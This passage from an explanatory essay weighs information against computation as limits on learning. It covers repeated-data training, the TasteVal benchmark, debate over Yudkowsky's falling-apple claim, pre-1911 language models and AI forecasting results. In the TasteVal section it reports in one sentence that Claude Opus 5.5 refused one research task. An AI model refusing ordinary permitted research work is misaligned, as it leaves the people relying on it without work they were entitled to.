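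Kim and colleagues also had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same design on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The new model predicted better than the first. By the data-processing inequality, the generated text can't contain information about language that was missing from the original, so a learner with unlimited computation would have gained nothing from it, and the new model's improvement came from extra computation.

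### A contest with a fixed dataset

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest in which everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens and the lowest loss on new text wins. The first entry, on February 26, reached a loss of 3.402 in 47 minutes on eight H100 AI chips. By April 23, the record on the track with no firm time limit was 3.001. That run took 68 hours on 32 chips and used about 350 times as much computation as the first.

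Better methods account for a good part of the gain. On a track limited to one hour on eight chips, contestants improved from 3.402 to 3.195 over the same two months, about half of the total improvement. A result from the contest's second day better isolates the effect of computation. An ensemble of eight copies of the opening model took nearly seven hours and reached 3.264.

In the same setting, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*, citing Solomonoff induction as a reason to average many models instead of perfecting one. Training each model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they save snapshots of a network during training. They repeatedly raise the learning rate to move the network away from its current solution, then lower it so that the network settles on another. They also train each later snapshot to imitate the one before it. Finally, they choose weights for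 the snapshots according to how well the weighted mixture predicts a small set of held-out text.

With 128 snapshots and 256 passes through the text in total, the method reached 3.003, while eight separately trained models with the same number of passes reached 3.048. It had matched those eight models after only about 56 passes. So the same data and a quarter of the passes were enough once the method improved, which is a further reason not to treat a flat curve as an informational limit. (The held-out text that sets the weights is a small amount of extra data, so not quite all of the gain comes from computation.)

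### How much data has computation replaced?

| Method | Fresh data it was worth | What happened with more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the text | About 4 times, after 4 passes | Gains then faded quickly |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times for trained models, 5.17 times by extrapolation | Each method levelled off, but combining them lowered the limit |
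| Averaged snapshots (Mandal and colleagues) | About 12 times at 256 passes | About 12.9 times at 960 passes |
| Hiding random words in the input (Xu, Wu and colleagues) | 1.3 times, in addition to strong weight decay | The gain in loss was greater for larger models |

The first row is an earlier finding that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises. The figures aren't directly comparable because each depends on its baseline. Kim and colleagues compare their models with a baseline that repeats its text a well-chosen number of times. Mandal and colleagues use a weaker baseline that trains on its text only once, and their corresponding figure for eight ordinary models is already about 10.

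The gains from any one method do level off. Going from 256 to 960 passes lowered Mandal and colleagues' loss by only 0.016. Qin and colleagues measured the same effect by rewriting the scaling law's last term as B/(D + ηD′)^b, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η is the value of each relative to a fresh token. As D′ grows, η shrinks so fast that ηD′ approaches a ceiling.

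For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted formula gives a ceiling of about four times the original text, so endless repetition would help as much as having five times as much text in all. For 7 billion parameters, which is beyond the sizes they tested, the ceiling falls to 1.5 times the original text. They call training "compute-bound" below the ceiling, because further passes still help. Training that has reached the ceiling is "data-bound", and only fresh text helps until the model itself becomes too small.

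"Data-bound" here means that data limited that particular method. Qin and colleagues didn't test ensembles, which might get more from the same text. A separate language model with its own training data generated the paraphrases, so paraphrasing could add outside information as well as computation.

Kim and colleagues found roughly the same fivefold saving on datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fits predict that it will persist at larger scales. Qin and colleagues predict that the gains from repetition shrink as models and datasets grow. Both could be right, since ensembles may keep helping where repetition doesn't. But the largest language models train on trillions of tokens, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that scale.

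Developers have a strong reason to find out which limit a system has hit, because training data may run short. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of web text grows by only 3% a year, far more slowly than the computation spent on training. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that systems could overcome a data shortage by training on their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. Only real-world interaction can supply new information, since practice in a simulation, like self-play in chess, is a form of computation.

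### Choosing which experiments to run

A system that does research has to decide what to observe, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well it decides. The benchmark's eight AI research tasks include selecting training data and adjusting a model to people's preferences. The system under test, the Researcher, proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and is not told whether it is working for a person or a model.

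Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of 24 experts tried each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt on each task is the human baseline. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, it has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 across the tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically need about 17 hours to reach the score that took the best expert 40.

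Because the Coder, the chip and the time limit are the same for everyone, the difference comes from which experiments the Researcher chooses and what it concludes from them. Thinking between experiments doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so a Researcher can save chip time by predicting a result instead of running the experiment, or by dropping an idea early.

Nearly all the experiments in TasteVal run programs on data that the Researcher can already read, so an agent with unlimited computation could work out their results without using the chip. By the unlimited-computation test, then, TasteVal mostly measures how well an agent uses limited computation, even though chip hours resemble the number of tries at a lock. In a laboratory that tests new drugs, well-chosen experiments would also reduce the number of real observations needed.

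Several of Jaffe and Sherburn's further experiments are versions of the diagnostic procedures:

- The fixed Coder acts as an oracle for programming. GPT-4 had a multiplier of only 0.03 even with its help, so weak programming can't explain that result.
- More computation for thinking seemed to help. When Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished, it became 1.38 times as efficient. The 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement.
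- Removing information seemed to hurt. When the researchers withheld the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this drop could also be chance.
- Repeating experiments gave a minimum error for predicting results. The researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. On a scale where guessing "same as last time" has an error of 0.61, chance variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the two.

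The last test separates error caused by randomness from all other error, but it doesn't separate error caused by missing information from error caused by limited computation. The predicting models were given descriptions of the experiments and earlier scores, so some of their remaining error could come from details missing from those inputs.

The overall result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments well on tasks of this kind. All eight tasks have quick, reliable scoring and fit on one chip, which makes them easier than much real research. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving it out for everyone barely changed the model's multiplier. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this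 way.

TasteVal also doesn't measure which problems are worth studying. Anthropic tests a related skill with TASTE, which consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers have compared. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred choice about 77% of the time. TASTE relies on people's preferences, whereas TasteVal relies on how the experiments turn out.

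### Comparisons with human learners

People seem to learn language from far less data than machines do. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta's Llama 3 (2024) trained on about 15 trillion tokens, around 100,000 times as many. But the two don't reach the same level of performance. Llama 3 can recall far more facts and use far more languages than any child, though it lacks a child's understanding of many things.

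The Slowrun dataset allows a closer comparison, since its 100 million tokens are about as much language as a person encounters in childhood. Mandal and colleagues' best ensemble answered 49% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gets about 25%. Many schoolchildren would do better, but they have also seen and handled the objects in the questions, and they can ask when they don't understand.

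Children also start with whatever evolution has given them. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Some people argue that this is too little to contain much knowledge, so machines should be able to learn from about as little data as children do. Others object that a genome can't build anything without a cell to read it and a mother's body to provide the right conditions, and that chemical marks on the DNA carry further information.

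That objection resembles the dispute over reference machines, because the length of a program depends on what the machine running it already supplies. Counting the information outside the genome probably doesn't change the total much. All animals share most of the cell's machinery, and even if everything outside the genome supplied nine times as much information as the genome itself, the total would be under 8 gigabytes. Identical twins differ in many small ways, but much of that variation comes from chance during development, not from knowledge that evolution passed on.

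The genome can hold at most 775 megabytes, which is a lot compared with what a child hears. If a word carries about ten bits, 100 million words carry a billion bits, about a sixth of that maximum. Much of the genome has no known function and most of the rest has nothing to do with learning, but there could still be room for a great deal of useful prior knowledge.

An ideal learner trained on trillions of tokens would gain little from the genome's information. Suppose a program of 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, could simulate a human learner. A predictor with unlimited computation and no genome would then have a total log loss at most about 64 billion bits higher than that learner's on the same data, by the inequality behind Solomonoff's bound. That is about 0.004 bits per token over 15 trillion tokens. So a lack of inherited information can't by itself explain why a machine would need trillions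 of tokens.

Inherited information could still matter to a limited learner, because the number of bits doesn't show how much computation they save. Evolution tried out nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and the genome records some of the results, much as AlphaZero's network stores the results of self-play. A few megabytes of inherited design might spare a child a search that no computer could complete.

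Games make it easier to give people and machines the same amount of experience. In a standard test on 26 Atari games, an agent gets about two hours of play per game, roughly as much as the human testers had. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which beat the testers' score on the median game. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, and it needed about 1/500 as much play as an earlier agent with similar scores. In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues also reached human-level scores from two hours of play, without planning, by training a much larger network and updating it more often for each step of play. Earlier agents had therefore not exhausted the information in two hours of play.

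The human testers still had an advantage over the agents because they already knew about ladders, keys and enemies. Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured such an advantage in 2018 by changing the appearance of a simple video game while keeping its structure. People finished the original in about two minutes, but they took more than 20 when the objects no longer looked or behaved as expected.

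## Could a superintelligence infer the laws of physics from a few images?

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, contains a well-known claim about how little data a very intelligent learner might need. Yudkowsky writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be under direct consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". The superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

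General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curving of space and time by matter. Newton's older theory explains it as a force between masses that weakens with the square of the distance. Where gravity is weak and things move slowly, the two theories predict almost the same motion.

Readers have interpreted the passage as making stronger or weaker claims. On one reading, the superintelligence would only consider general relativity, meaning that it would work out the theory and give it some probability. On another, it would rank the theory highly among all explanations of what it has seen. On a third, the frames would confirm the theory by providing evidence that favours it over its rivals. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, though he implies that it would rank Newtonian mechanics near the top.

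The story is about a world with an average IQ of 140, where stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second. Each change is a bit, and after about seven weeks people have a grid of 4,194,304 bits. After years of analysis, the two main theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space and that it encodes a cellular automaton. When a second grid starts to arrive ten years later, its first 128 bits rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid is the first to show how things accelerate, and people have to revise their physics substantially. The fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted. The people in the story come up with their theories by thinking, but they need new data to choose between them.

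Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, since one new bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. He illustrates this limit with Solomonoff induction and argues that nobody, not even Einstein, has come anywhere near it. The low bound on the errors of Solomonoff's predictor supports him on this point. Whether the apple is a good example depends on what the frames contain.

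### What the apple's motion can confirm

Suppose the webcam takes 20 frames a second, so that three frames span 0.1 seconds. An apple that starts from rest falls ½ × 9.8 × 0.1² metres in that time, or about 4.9 cm. If the picture covers a height of one metre with 1,000 rows of pixels, the apple moves 49 pixels.

At the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by a fraction of about GM/(rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This fraction is about 7 × 10^(−10), so the difference over the apple's fall is

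7 × 10^(−10) × 0.049 m ≈ 3 × 10^(−11) m.

That is less than the radius of a hydrogen atom, and about 30 million times smaller than a pixel.

An observer can locate the apple more precisely than one pixel by averaging over many. Suppose it averages over a million pixels and finds the position to within a thousandth of a pixel, with errors that follow a bell curve. The expected evidence for the correct theory is the square of the difference between the theories' predictions divided by twice the square of the error, which comes to less than a billionth of a bit. Even this assumes the observer already knows exactly how fast the apple should fall according to Newton. With only three positions, it can calculate one acceleration but has nothing to compare it with, so it couldn't distinguish a tiny correction from a slightly heavier Earth.

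Therefore no observer can confirm general relativity from the apple's motion, however much it computes. This limit comes from the webcam rather than the size of the scene, since atomic clocks can detect relativity's effect on the passage of time over a height difference of about a millimetre.

### Simpler explanations of the fall

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argued that Yudkowsky's passage is wrong or at least misleading. titotal criticizes a strong reading, in which three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the list, and one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass would give general relativity a fairly high probability. titotal acknowledges that weaker readings are possible, but argues that the important question is whether anyone could use the knowledge gained from the frames, since a monkey with a typewriter could also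 produce the equations.

The first few images would teach an observer a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings shift suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that its speed can change. But titotal points out that returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 of a steady fall adds very little to the first 20. More pixels don't always help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more than a toy camera.

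Several explanations simpler than Newton's fit the fall equally well. The ground might exert the same constant pull on everything, or objects might naturally speed up unless something stops them. The camera might be on a steadily accelerating spaceship. Explaining the fall by an attraction between masses requires assuming an object out of view about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times farther away.

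The frames also contain no sign that masses attract each other. Two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^(−12) newtons. With no other forces, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives about a tenth of this distance because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a lead ball of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

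Three frames are not enough to distinguish Newton's law of gravitation from a constant pull. Under Newton's law, the pull grows slightly as the apple gets closer to the Earth's centre, but over 0.1 seconds this makes the apple fall only an extra 1.3 × 10^(−10) metres, about the width of a hydrogen atom.

Einstein built general relativity on the idea that someone in a small closed box can't tell steady acceleration from gravity. An observer who noticed that gravity and an accelerating spaceship could both explain the apple's fall would have one of Einstein's main clues. This would give the observer a reason to think of the theory, but not evidence that it is true.

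Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that a real picture contains more than a falling apple. It may show shadows, sky and grass, drops of water that bend light, and coloured fringes where the lens has focused red and blue differently. An observer who worked out how light behaves might then infer the equations of electromagnetism, and from those special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time. Anyone who accepts special relativity has good reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance.

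Each of these steps needs evidence, however, and a webcam is a poor instrument for collecting it. It records only three numbers per pixel, the brightness through red, green and blue filters, which are too few to reconstruct a full spectrum. Sensor noise would usually hide the finer patterns that reveal the physics of light.

At the end of the post, titotal reveals that both example pictures are computer graphics. The programs that drew them use neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so one can't argue that such pictures could exist only in a world with general relativity. Defenders answer that artists copied the apple and the grass from real ones, so the pictures are still evidence of a world that contains apples and artists. In Yudkowsky's description of the theoretical limit, an observer with infinite computing power would simulate every universe with simple physics and look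 for those where some process produces the observed data.

### A kilobyte of theory and megabytes of pixels

Another defence compares the length of the laws with the amount of data in the images. By one estimate, a program of less than a kilobyte (8,000 bits) could encode general relativity or quantum field theory. Three one-megapixel colour frames contain 72 million bits before compression, about 9,000 times as many. Solomonoff's prior gives an 8,000-bit program a weight of 2^(−8,000), and the frames could in principle provide many times the evidence needed to offset that low weight.

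But data favour one theory over another only if they have different probabilities under the two theories. Most of the 72 million bits record the apple's skin, the lighting and sensor noise, and switching from Newton's theory to Einstein's doesn't improve the prediction of any of these. Suppose general relativity takes 500 bits more to state than a constant downward pull, and both give the frames the same probability. The weight of general relativity then stays at 2^(−500) times that of its rival, however many such frames the observer sees.

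A program that uses the laws of physics to reproduce the frames also has to specify where the camera is, what it is pointing at and how light becomes pixels. This description may be much longer than the laws themselves. A crude program that moves a red patch down a still background can leave most of it out, so it may be shorter even if its rules are more arbitrary. The physics program would make up for its extra length over a long and varied record, because the same laws explain many different scenes, but three frames of one scene allow little of this reuse.

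People also disagree about whether general relativity is more complicated than Newton's theory. Einstein's field equations fit on one short line if the mathematics of curved spaces is already available, but written out in full they are ten coupled equations. Critics add that anyone programming a simulation of a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant acceleration. Defenders reply that this argument confuses the length of a law with the work of computing its effects, and that Solomonoff's prior penalises only length.

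Much of this disagreement is about the reference machine, and pictures of an apple can't determine which machine to use. Newton's theory is shorter on a machine with flat space built in, but building in curved geometry would narrow or reverse the difference.

If the frames show little besides the fall, neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's deserves a high rank. For detailed real images and an observer with unlimited computation, nobody has worked out where general relativity would rank, and the answer would depend on the prior. Yudkowsky was right to hedge about general relativity, but three frames of a falling apple don't support his implied confidence in Newtonian mechanics.

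### Can a real agent afford the search?

An agent needs no data to consider a theory. Solomonoff's predictor gives every computable hypothesis some weight before the first frame arrives, so Yudkowsky's claim about considering general relativity is true but trivial for this ideal agent. A real agent first has to find the theory, which takes computation.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, which a computer scientist published in 2023 under the name OMN, argues that this computation may be infeasible. The essay uses the term "maximum inference" for everything that could be inferred from the data given unlimited time. OMN believes that the maximum inference from the apple frames doesn't include a theory of gravity, and doubts that any superintelligence could extract the theory even if it did.

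The essay's main comparison is to the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map determines the answer, and checking every route would find it, but 200 cities have about 10^372 routes. OMN concludes that an exact solution for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, even on computers millions of times more powerful than the best supercomputers.

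That is true only of checking every route. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. As with the hardness results for reinforcement learning, a bad worst case doesn't show that a particular instance is infeasible to solve. OMN also admits that the comparison is loose, because nobody has defined "discover gravity" precisely enough to count the steps, which may turn out to be few.

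The essay's other argument is stronger. Inferences build on one another, just as people learn to multiply before they learn to raise numbers to powers. A system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has from training or from its design. OMN therefore argues that a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is mathematically impossible, and predicts that training will be slow and wasteful, especially at the beginning.

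A blind search would be hopeless, because there are about 10^2,408 possible programs of 8,000 bits. Einstein instead built general relativity on the geometry of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier, by the 1850s. An agent can develop mathematics by thinking alone, so the knowledge it reuses need not all come from observation. Once its language includes curved geometry, the rest of the theory has a much shorter description and so, as with Levin search, takes far less time to find.

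Other defenders suggest heuristics. An agent could first build a rough model of the video, then look for simple theories that would produce such a model. If the rough model contained symmetries, the agent could start with theories that share them. It would not have to simulate a universe for each candidate, just as physicists can study an equation without solving it in every case.

One commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* adds that a superintelligence could keep millions of hypotheses in memory and base its decisions on all of them, weighted by probability, rather than settle on a single explanation. OMN replies that the superintelligence would still have to generate those hypotheses, just as Go programs had to learn from self-play which moves to consider.

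Another commenter accepts that learning speed has limits, but expects them to be surprisingly high compared with what people achieve. Computers also have limits on how fast they can multiply, but the commenter wouldn't bet on all of humanity to multiply faster than a ZX81, a home computer from 1981. The criticism is fair because the essay doesn't estimate where the limits lie.

So the claim that a superintelligence would consider general relativity holds, provided that it has enough mathematics and time to think. The apple would add little beyond evidence that something makes objects accelerate. But having the theory early would help the agent work out which observations would test it. It could check whether Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives an older figure of 38.) It could also check whether starlight that grazes the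 Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, a prediction astronomers first tested during a solar eclipse.

### Asking a model from 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes assessing AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover scientific breakthroughs.

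A model trained on the scientific literature up to 1911 would have far more evidence than three pictures of an apple. That literature included centuries of astronomy, the unexplained motion of Mercury, special relativity, Riemann's geometry and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Einstein completed general relativity four years later with few new observations, so the evidence available in 1911 was enough for at least one person to find the theory.

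A success would therefore show that the model could do the necessary thinking, but not that a few images are enough. A failure would be harder to interpret. It could come from too little computation or a poor training method, or from gaps in the surviving text, since Einstein also had teachers, colleagues and everyday experience of the physical world.

Researchers have so far tried other dates. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a survey of these attempts published in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein reach general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks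 up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing text that sounded like the physics of the period but showed no grasp of how the phenomena were related.

This is weak evidence about what larger systems could do. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that version has 3.29 billion parameters and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words. The card lists reinforcement learning for discovery as the last stage of training. If someone who knows modern physics decides which answers to reward, the rewards give the model information from after 1900.

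Leaks of later knowledge would also make a success hard to interpret. The standard base for Hla's models was trained on some text from after 1900, so he made a stricter version. Nick Levine and colleagues built a larger model, Talkie, with a cutoff around 1930, and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and other English text. Its developers scanned the pages with older text-recognition software because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts into historical documents. Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

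*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One test measures a model's surprise at a short description of each event together with its year. For models trained on historical text, surprise starts to rise around the cutoff date and stays higher for later events. In a second test, the model answers questions about the events, and a correct answer about something after the cutoff suggests a leak. But a model could pass both tests even if its training data included a later physics textbook with the wrong date on it, and a single such book could spoil the experiment.

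*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary, so that a model can't simply recognise the question. This makes it harder for the model to recite a known answer, but it may still have learned the solution under another name.

Some researchers expect the 1911 experiment to fail whatever the size of the model. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein invented the axioms of general relativity by abduction, the kind of reasoning that proposes a new explanation. In this account, Einstein had too little data to reach the theory by generalising from observations, and couldn't have deduced its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but calls it structurally incapable of inventing them.

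Einstein had little data, which supports Yudkowsky's broader point because it shows that someone with the right background can reach a deep theory from little new evidence. Solomonoff's predictor would need no such leap, so Zahavy's objection is about how existing systems search for theories. Small historical models can't show that the difficulty is permanent. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, calls this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan adds that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

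Mullainathan and colleagues also tested whether a model can find a physical law when data are plentiful. They gave an AI model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but inferred a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. A Solomonoff predictor with the same data would have had strong reason to favor the one short law that accounts for all the orbits. Unlike an observer with three frames of an apple, the model had enough evidence to find the correct law but did not find it.

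## What do these limits imply about how capable a superintelligence could be?

Almost every task has a limit that no agent can exceed. This counts against the idea of a vastly superhuman AI only if the limit is close to human performance. In tic-tac-toe it is, because any careful player can force a draw, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat one. Perfect play is also the limit in chess, but people are far below it. Based on their ratings, the world champion could expect to score only one or two points in a hundred games against the best programs, and nobody knows how far those programs are from perfect play.

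Any comparison with people also depends on which people are meant. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report from Google DeepMind, requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report fixes the year because people could otherwise match any superintelligence by building one and using it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with people who use AI. The human level then rises with every advance in AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone is the more intelligent of the two.

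### What AIXI establishes

The DeepMind researchers put AIXI at the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence, above human-level AI and superintelligence. By the unlimited-computation test, a person who fails to learn something that AIXI would learn from the same history had enough information to learn it. For example, the output of a pseudorandom generator looks like noise to a person, but Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict it.

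A lack of information therefore does not rule out a learner far more general than people. This conclusion requires only that the data contain much more information than people extract from them, so it holds despite the objections to calling AIXI optimal, which concern its prior and its tendency to stop exploring.

The theory of AIXI doesn't show whether anyone could have enough computing power to run such a learner. Brute-force approximations need far too much computation, so the DeepMind researchers have more hope for large networks trained to predict varied data, with planning added. They think this could in principle make substantial progress towards AIXI, but say the arguments for this are incomplete and inconclusive.

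AIXI's top position on the scale also doesn't show how far it would outperform people at any particular task. At Lock A, where each failed try rules out one setting, AIXI would on average need as many tries as a person who kept track of the settings already tried. At Lock B, whose display shows the scrambled code, it would open the door at once. The Legg-Hutter score averages over both kinds of task and infinitely many others, and nobody can calculate it for a person. The DeepMind researchers add that a specialised algorithm might even beat AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks.

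They list six kinds of limit that would bind a superintelligence. The second and third columns below apply the distinction between information and computation to their list.

| Limit | What it restricts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, such as the speed of light and the energy needed to erase a bit | Computation | Established physical law |
| Real time: some processes can't be simulated well enough and have to run their course | Information, which arrives only as fast as the process runs | Depends on the process |
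| Physical manipulation: building things takes time, energy and materials | Action, even when the agent knows what to do | Depends on the task |
| Ignorance and imprecise measurement | Information | Provable within a model of the task |
| Complexity theory | Computation | Mostly conditional on unproved assumptions, and usually about worst cases |
| Logic, such as the halting problem | What any program can compute | Proved |

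The researchers concede that this list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. All six limits also apply to people, and the list gives no estimate of how far any of them is from human performance.

In the same report, however, DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner suggests that systems trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts, because forming a new one takes an agent that experiences the world. If so, a single AI might level off at about human intelligence, although large groups of AIs could still go further. This "abstraction barrier" is a hypothesis about one way of building AI, not a limit on information or computation in general, since Solomonoff's predictor includes every computable concept from the start.

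### Are people already near the limit in forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor think machines can far surpass people only in the few real-world tasks where human weaknesses, mainly slowness, matter as much as they do in chess. In many other tasks, they argue, most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and people have already removed nearly all the error that can be removed. They give two examples, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either task, especially teams with simple automated tools.

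Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a limit of information. Such a limit certainly exists, but they don't prove that people are near it, though they do make a prediction that others can test.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that there is no reason to put the limit at the human level. Someone asked to name the best possible forecasters would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, to "superforecasters" (amateurs with exceptional records, identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock) by 2010, and to teams of superforecasters by 2020. Each group turned out not to be the limit. It concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that people may be closer to the limit there than in most fields.

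The forecasting site Metaculus runs the most direct test. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The score is based on log loss. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. The scores below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

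| Season | Bots' score against professionals | How much higher the professionals' probability typically was |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

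We would expect the bots and the professionals to tie if both had reached the limit, but also for a while if the bots were in the process of overtaking the professionals. Two close seasons can't distinguish these possibilities. For spring, Metaculus gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, and warns against reading the result as a proven tie.

The tied score can't be the limit, because averaging the two teams' forecasts would beat it. Suppose one team gives an event a probability of 60% and the other gives it 80%. The log loss of the average forecast, 70%, is lower than the average of the two teams' losses, by about 1 point on the Metaculus scale if the event occurs and 6 points if it doesn't. The same is true of any two different forecasts, so if two teams have equal scores but disagree on some questions, averaging their forecasts beats both. These two teams did disagree.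 In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. A better score than either team's was therefore possible, though this argument doesn't show how much better it could be.

That room is difficult to measure directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander explains that forecasting has no absolute scale, because a perfect record on easy questions means nothing, so forecasters can only be compared with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* accordingly uses the superforecasters' median as a reference point that AI may exceed. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from that median, though the comparison is indirect because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions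 in 2024. In October 2025, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the best language model still had an average squared error of 0.101 on ForecastBench, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting accuracy may have a ceiling. Part of ForecastBench consists of questions from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, by August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price after correction for the number of tests. The top AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The price may already contain nearly everything that anyone could know, but a test strict enough to allow for 527 comparisons would also miss a small real advantage.

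Results from the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, suggest the opposite. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August 2026 that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has since worked with a company that makes such bots. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken first and second place. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that the open problem is how well this carries over to other questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if one party won an election.

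Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not clearly failed, but their explanation for it has lost support. When the bots were 20 points behind people, it was still plausible that they would level off below them. The bots have since closed nearly all of that gap. Their progress did not visibly slow near the human level until the last two seasons, and the results from those seasons are too noisy to show a plateau.

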